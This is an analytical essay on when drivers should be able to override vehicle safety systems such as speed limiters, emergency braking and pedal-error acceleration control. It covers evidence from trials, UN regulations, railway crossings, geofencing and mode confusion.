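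The evidence suggests that letting drivers override speed assistance removes much of the benefit. In 2005, Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate predicted that equipping every British car with speed assistance based on fixed limits would reduce fatal crashes by 18% if it only informed drivers, and by 37% if it prevented them from exceeding the limit. They calculated these figures from the relation between speed and crashes rather than observing them in real traffic, but the difference between them is plausible. Samantha Jamson found in 2006 that drivers who enjoyed speeding were less inclined to use a system they could turn off, so the drivers who would benefit most are the most likely to go without it.

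New York City tried a stricter speed limiter on its own vehicles, beginning with fifty in 2022. It kept them to the speed limit, but drivers could press a button to suspend it for a few seconds. The US transport department's Volpe Center found that the share of time drivers spent more than 11 miles per hour over the limit fell by 64%. The drivers were city employees whose employer could check their driving, so private owners might use the button more often.

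Supporters of override usually defend brief speeding with the example of overtaking. To pass a lorry with a one-second gap before and after, a car has to gain about 65 metres on it. If the lorry is doing 80 km/h and the car keeps to a limit of 90, this takes 23 seconds and 585 metres. At 110 km/h it takes 8 seconds and 240 metres, so the car spends less time in the oncoming lane.

The sums are right, but they apply once the driver has decided to overtake. Someone who knows that the car will not exceed 90 has good reason to stay behind the lorry. The danger arises mainly when the limit comes as a surprise, for instance because the car misreads a sign while it is alongside the lorry. A driver may also need to accelerate out of the way of a vehicle that is about to hit him, or to get someone to hospital. Such cases are rare, but a car cannot distinguish them from ordinary impatience, and errors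 about the limit are common enough to matter. (Limits also depend on the place, which a car has to identify correctly.)

### Paternalism and the risk to others

Many drivers object that a car that enforces the speed limit treats them like children. Paternalism means restricting someone's freedom for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. A seat belt law arguably fails Mill's test, since it mainly protects the wearer.

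Smids, in *The Moral Case for Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (2018), defends compulsory speed control by arguing that speeding drivers impose risks on people who have not accepted them. On this argument, a device that prevents speeding is no more paternalistic than a law against firing a gun in the street.

Two drivers, one travelling at 50 km/h and the other at 60, see a child step out at the same moment. Both react after one second and brake at 9 metres per second squared. The first car stops after about 25 metres. After the same distance, the second is still going at 42 km/h. The higher speed saves the driver two minutes on a ten-kilometre journey but puts the child at greater risk for no benefit to the child.

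The reply is somewhat weaker on an empty motorway at night, where a speeding driver endangers mostly himself, although he cannot be sure that the road is empty. It is also weaker because speed limits are crude, and some are lower than safety requires. A driver who exceeds a badly chosen limit by 5 km/h may impose less risk than one who obeys the limit in fog.

Another objection is that if the car prevents speeding, it takes responsibility away from drivers. They no longer obey the law by choice, and they may stop thinking about what speed suits the conditions. Kalle Grill and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist considered a similar worry in 2012 about alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. They defended fitting interlocks to all cars and did not think this would relieve drivers of responsibility. The worry is slightly stronger for speed, because the limit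 is only a maximum and drivers who rely on the system to enforce it must still judge when to go slower.

Harm to others may justify the speed limit without justifying a car that drivers cannot override. The law can deter deliberate speeding by punishing it afterwards, but a fine cannot deter a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake, because he is not choosing to do anything wrong. For most drivers, then, the state can allow the override and penalise its abuse, and keep the lock-out for errors that no penalty can deter.

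### Limiters for repeat offenders

Some drivers keep speeding despite the penalties, and several American jurisdictions have passed laws that use speed limiters to take that choice away from them. The District of Columbia passed its law in 2024, and Virginia became the first state to pass one in 2025. Since 1 July 2026, a Virginia judge has been able to order a limiter for someone convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 miles per hour (161 km/h), typically for two to six months and as an alternative to suspending the licence.

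Washington State's law, also from 2025, takes effect in January 2029. It requires people who have lost their licence for excessive speeding or reckless driving to use a speed limiter if they want to drive again. Its supporters named it after a woman and three children killed near Seattle in 2024 by a driver travelling at about 112 miles per hour.

Unlike an emergency lock-out, these limiters are justified by a court's finding that the driver cannot be trusted with the choice, not by a claim that the car judges each situation better than he does. The driver can defend himself at a hearing first, and the restriction ends on a fixed date. It is also milder than the usual penalty of suspending his licence, which bans him from driving at all, and many people drive despite a suspension.

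Virginia's programme is only a few months old, too new to show an effect on crashes. In a Dutch field trial with about fifty serious speed offenders, published in 2014, a limiter reduced speeding more than a device that only monitored and informed drivers, but the offenders largely returned to their old habits afterwards. A 2011 review of fifteen studies found the same pattern with alcohol interlocks. Drivers with an interlock were typically about two-thirds less likely to be arrested again for drink-driving while the device was in the car, but the advantage disappeared once it was removed. A term of two to six months may therefore protect the public only while it lasts.

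Even here, legislators have hesitated to remove the override completely. According to press reports on the Washington law, drivers will be able to exceed the limit up to three times a month. That is enough for an emergency drive to hospital or a limit the device has got wrong, but not enough to speed regularly.

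## How road type and location change which functions qualify

A car's location affects its speed, who is near it and why its driver might want to accelerate. A rule could therefore let a function run without driver override in some places but not in others.

### Two kinds of spatial boundary

One kind of boundary moves with the car and encloses the space in which something must happen before a function may act. Examples are the car's own lane for lane keeping, the stopping distance for automatic emergency braking (AEB), and the metre or so in front of the bumper for acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE). This space often grows with speed. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a gap to the car ahead of at least 2 metres at 7 km/h and 26.7 metres at 60 km/h.

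The other kind of limit is fixed on the map. It may follow a class of road, such as motorways, or a geofence, a line on a digital map that the car checks its position against. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the exemption procedure for the EU approval of automated vehicles* (2019) asked manufacturers to declare the road types and geographical area where a system could drive. The system had to recognise whether it was inside this operational design domain and work only there. People also had to be able to override or deactivate it easily and immediately, although the system could briefly delay deactivation for safety.

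A car can check a physical boundary around it with its own sensors, and the driver can usually see what the sensors detect. A boundary that exists only on a map is invisible on the road, and the car needs a correct map and position to apply it.

Some rules depend on location without using a map. Under the original UN regulation on AEB, a car may turn the function off by itself in situations such as off-road driving and car washes. In a car wash, large objects approach the car and touch it, and braking would achieve nothing.

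### What a mistake costs in each place

A lock-out is worthwhile only if the car is right often enough to outweigh the harm it does when it is wrong. Both kinds of harm depend on the place:

| Place | False activation that the driver cannot interrupt | Mistaken override |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | The car may stop in fast traffic | High-speed collision with the vehicle ahead |
| Rural road | Rear-end collision, or a car stuck in the oncoming lane while overtaking | High-speed collision, sometimes head-on |
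| City street | A jolt, or a rear-end collision at lower speed | Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist |
| Junction | The car may stop in the path of crossing traffic | Collision with a pedestrian or crossing vehicle |
| Car park | Usually a short delay | Low-speed collision with a person, car or building |
| Work zone | The car may stop suddenly or steer the wrong way | Collision with a worker or stationary vehicle |

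Much of the difference between roads comes from speed. The model driver in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, and cancelling a false activation probably takes at least as long. In that time, braking at 9 metres per second squared slows a car by 37 km/h. A car going slower than this has already stopped, so the override cannot prevent the sudden stop, although it may help the driver to set off again. If the car was travelling at 130 km/h, the driver could cancel the braking at 93 km/h and carry on.

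The United Nations wrote its original AEB regulation for cars and vans "primarily used within urban driving conditions". The function must work at speeds up to 60 km/h, and manufacturers may extend it to motorway speeds. The rule that lets the driver interrupt the braking was therefore written mainly for towns, but it is most useful on faster roads.

Drivers behind are at risk in both places. Suppose a car brakes at 9 metres per second squared for no reason, and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If both cars were travelling at 30 km/h, the second hits the first at that speed, before its driver has braked. If they were travelling at 130 km/h, they collide at a closing speed of about 49 km/h. The impact speeds therefore differ much less than the travel speeds. The greater danger on the motorway is a further collision, because a car is now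 stopped in a lane where the next driver may arrive at 130 km/h.

Motorways have fewer kinds of object to classify than city streets, but false alarms still occur there. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, cite research in which overpasses and signs set off false alerts in heavy vehicles. The case for keeping the override is strong on motorways because the driver has time to use it and an unnecessary stop can be fatal.

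Car parks are the easiest place to justify a lock-out, although the benefit may be smaller than the worst crashes suggest. The *Pedal Misapplication Study* by TRL, a British transport research company, found that pedal-error crashes were mild compared with others in its database, mainly because the cars started at low speed. But wrongly blocking the accelerator in a car park usually does even less harm than these crashes do, so ACPE can pass the test there even if it doesn't prevent many deaths.

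Just over half of road deaths in the European Union happen on rural roads, nearly two-fifths in towns and fewer than a tenth on motorways. Drivers on rural roads often have good reasons to accelerate hard or cross a lane marking, particularly when overtaking, so a lock-out is harder to defend on the roads where most deaths happen.

The driver's judgement matters most in work zones, where old lane markings may lead towards a barrier and a worker with a flag may direct cars into the oncoming lane. If the car steers back towards the old marking, the driver must be able to override it at once. Emergency braking can still help, since workers on foot are close to traffic, but steel plates, cones and narrow lanes make obstacles harder to identify.

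### False activations on London buses

City streets also test the timing of AEB. Gong and Wang studied this in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, hosted by Volvo Buses. They analysed 3,160 recordings from 20 Volvo buses on regular London routes between December 2023 and May 2026. The system ran in shadow mode, which recorded when it would have braked but did not apply the brakes.

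They counted an activation as false if it met either of two conditions:

- The time to collision (TTC) was longer than a threshold when the braking command came. The threshold was 1.4 seconds or the speed in metres per second divided by six, whichever was longer. At 40 km/h this gives 1.85 seconds.
- The driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the activation.

Of 123 activations above 10 km/h, 63 met at least one condition and 60 met neither. Twenty-one met only the first condition, 21 met only the second, and 21 met both.

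The 51% false share depends heavily on the second condition. The rule would count an activation as false when the driver did not brake because they had not noticed a cyclist, which is when the bus most needs to brake. Using only the first condition, the share falls to 42 of 123 activations, or 34%. This figure is also uncertain, because only 57 of the 123 activations had a valid TTC. The study reports false activations as a share of all activations, not as a rate per kilometre, and it covers no other type of road for comparison.

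In 38 of the activations, there was a real object ahead, but the TTC was above the threshold. The system would have braked earlier than the researchers' rule required, perhaps just before the driver responded. Such early activations are likely to be common in a city, where buses routinely pass close to people and parked cars.

Which functions qualify depends on the vehicle as well as the road. Early braking that annoys the occupants of a car can throw a standing bus passenger to the floor. Locking out driver override would therefore require a more reliable system on a bus than in a car on the same road.

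### Railway crossings and junctions

Blocking the accelerator is not always safe, even at low speed. Suppose a driver follows a queue onto a railway crossing and the barriers close in front of and behind the car. The usual advice in Japan and the United States is to drive through the barrier, which can bend or break. The driver then has to accelerate towards an obstacle about a metre away, which closely resembles the pedal error ACPE is designed to stop.

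A car that has to move six metres to clear the track needs about 2.4 seconds at an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Under American rules, the barrier must be down at least five seconds before the train arrives. A driver who spends a few of those seconds working out why the accelerator has no effect may not clear the track in time.

UN Regulation 175 lets manufacturers choose very different responses, because its test allows a slow impact. A car could pass either by limiting its speed to 7 km/h or by cutting power completely. The first design would push against the barrier and could cover the six metres in about three seconds if it kept moving, while the second would stay on the track.

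Some Toyota cars have a parking function that brakes and limits power. According to their owner's manuals, if the function acts unnecessarily, for example at a railway crossing, the braking ends after about two seconds and the driver can move off by pressing the accelerator again. This is sensible because it stops the first press, which may be a mistake, but lets the driver escape without searching a menu.

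Junctions can produce a similar conflict. When the car ahead starts to pull out, a driver waiting close behind may press the accelerator hard to follow it through a gap in traffic. If ACPE treats the car ahead as an obstacle, the driver may lose power halfway into the junction.

On 8 September 2026, the UN group working on a global version of the ACPE rules discussed unwarranted activation at intersections and railway crossings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026). Germany, Japan, Canada, Britain and South Korea described their vehicle tests, but the summary gives no results.

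In July, Canada had told the group that it still needed to define procedures for tests that deliberately try to provoke false activations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its research plan for August and September covered a 2026 Honda Passport, Subaru Solterra and Toyota Prius. The tests were to vary how quickly the accelerator is pressed and the obstacle's distance and type, and to examine how ultrasonic sensors respond to different materials. The material matters at a crossing because a thin barrier may not reflect sound as a wall does.

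Japan planned to test a Suzuki Swift and a Daihatsu Move in late October and November, again varying the distance and the speed of the pedal press. GlobalAutoRegs gives early January 2027 as the date for its summary of results. South Korea is studying how fast drivers, particularly elderly ones, press the accelerator in normal use, but does not expect to present results in 2026. That study could help establish whether a fast press is good evidence of a mistake.

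These tests concern existing designs. By May 2026, no vehicle had received approval under Regulation 175, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers were already selling cars with ACPE, but their systems used different combinations of ultrasonic sensors, cameras and radar, and the makers' performance figures were not directly comparable.

The group's agenda for its 10 November 2026 meeting lists research outcomes and possible conclusions. The group then plans to meet in Japan from 12 to 14 January 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Any conclusions in November would therefore come before Japan had finished its analysis. A useful rule would require tests at a simulated crossing and junction and set a maximum time before a driver could regain power.

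### Road and speed limits in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 allows the system only on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original text capped its speed at 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 keeps that cap for systems that cannot change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre and allows others up to 130 km/h.

Within these limits, the manufacturer must set the system's maximum speed according to how far ahead its sensors can detect objects. The system must always be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. It must also lower its maximum speed when weather or other conditions reduce the detection range, so it may have to drive much more slowly in heavy rain than on the same road in clear weather.

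The regulation allows for pedestrians on the permitted roads, such as a driver who has left a broken-down car. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who walks across the car's path at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it only has to use strategies that reduce the risk of a collision.

A simple calculation shows why this becomes difficult at about that speed. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h takes 1.26 seconds to get from the edge of a 3.5-metre lane to its centre. Suppose the car would reach the pedestrian at that moment if it kept its speed. If the system takes 0.35 seconds to react and build up brake pressure, the TTC is down to 0.91 seconds when the braking begins. At 9 metres per second squared, a car can stop within the remaining distance from up to about 59 km/h. At 130 km/h it would have to begin braking at a TTC of 2.0 seconds, while the pedestrian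 was still outside the lane and might not step into it. (The regulation does not give this derivation, and better sensors may allow earlier braking.)

The road limits also restrict where the car may suppress a driver's input that would cause a collision. Once the car leaves the permitted roads, the system must ask the driver to take over, and after the handover it may no longer suppress the driver's input. The regulation's introduction still states that the driver can override the system at any time. In May 2026, Britain proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" there and removing an outdated reference to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

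National borders also matter because traffic rules can change along the same road. In September 2026 the UN working party supported new procedures for lane-keeping systems that operate in several countries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would have to explain how the system identifies local traffic rules and what testing they have done for each territory. The authority granting approval would consult the other countries at least 30 days beforehand. The UN's vehicle regulation forum is due to vote on the change in March 2027.

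Road classes can also be hard to define. In May 2026, the group drafting the rules for driver assistance asked for guidance on using such systems on "highway-like roads", according to GlobalAutoRegs. A fast road may have a central barrier and still have junctions where traffic crosses. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Announcing an operational design domain gives little protection if the car does not enforce it, and US crash investigators criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system.

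### Geofenced speed control

Researchers tested location-based speed control in Lund, Sweden, in 2000 and 2001. They fitted 284 vehicles with an accelerator that became stiff at the speed limit. The system determined the limit by comparing the vehicle's satellite position with a digital map of the city. Drivers could override it by pressing harder. András Várhelyi and colleagues reported in 2004 that drivers complied with the limits much better and that their journeys took no longer.

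Interest in geofencing grew again after April 2017, when a man drove a stolen lorry into people on a Stockholm shopping street and killed five. The Swedish government commissioned its transport administration to test geofencing with industry and cities. In Gothenburg, Volvo has used geofences to limit the speed of city buses automatically in selected zones.

The right override depends on the geofence's purpose. The Lund design works well for helping ordinary drivers keep to the limit, because most people will not push through the resistance without a reason. An attacker would press harder, so a geofence meant to stop attacks needs a lock-out. Even with a lock-out, an attacker might jam the satellite signal, and a lorry at 30 km/h can still kill people in a crowd.

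Emergency braking can act in such cases without data on the vehicle's location. German media reported that automatic braking stopped the lorry after 70 to 80 metres in the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market. The braking system responded to what the lorry hit or was about to hit, so it did not need a list of protected streets.

Rental electric scooters are limited more strictly than cars. In Stockholm and many other cities, they slow automatically in mapped zones, and the rider cannot override the limit. This is easier to accept on a scooter than in a car on a motorway, because a rider who loses power can step off and push the scooter to the side of the road.

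### When the map or position is wrong

Satellite positioning is typically accurate to about five metres under an open sky, but tall buildings can increase the error to tens of metres. An error of that size can make a car on a motorway appear to be on the service road beside it. Where a road is elevated above a street, even perfect horizontal coordinates don't show which of the two the car is on. Cars can correct many of these errors using cameras and their recent route, but a new road layout or temporary speed limit may be missing from the map.

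The consequences of a position or map error depend on what the car does with its position. Suppose a speed limiter wrongly applies a 50 km/h limit to a car travelling at 110 km/h. If it slows the car at 1 metre per second squared, the driver has about 17 seconds to notice and override the limit by pressing the accelerator. An override works well here because the car slows gradually. Without one, the car would hold up fast traffic until its position or map was corrected.

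A system under Regulation 157 that wrongly detects that it has left the motorway must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it could stop in a motorway lane. The opposite error is worse because the system would be driving on a road with cyclists and oncoming traffic. A car that cannot reliably determine its position should therefore not activate such a system.

When a function can lock out the driver, using a map to give the driver more control is safer than using it to take control away. Carmakers could use a map to turn ACPE off near railway crossings, whose locations are well known. If a position error turned ACPE off in a nearby car park, the driver would temporarily lose protection against pedal error. But the map might omit a crossing, so the driver would also need a way to regain power that works everywhere.

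### Whether changing rules confuse drivers

A car that responds to the accelerator on one street but not on the next may confuse its driver. Researchers call this problem mode confusion, and it has a long history in aviation. In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, because the same control served both modes. Many drivers never read the manual, so they may understand their car's modes less well than pilots, who train for the modes of their aircraft.

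To prevent such confusion, Regulation 157 requires a dedicated signal while the system is active and an optical warning when it switches off. These should help drivers know who is driving. Drivers are less likely to learn from them that the car may suppress their steering before the motorway exit but not after they have taken over.

A boundary that the driver can see is easier to understand. If the car does not accelerate when it is a metre from a wall, the driver can connect this with the wall once he has calmed down. When a geofence blocks acceleration, the driver can see no reason for it outside the car and, if he is in a hurry, may conclude that the accelerator has failed.

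A lock-out can protect a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake, even if he doesn't understand the rule or has never heard of ACPE. But a driver trapped on a railway crossing needs to know how to make the car move. Designers could therefore vary where a lock-out acts, as long as drivers can always override it the same way, such as by releasing the accelerator and pressing it again.
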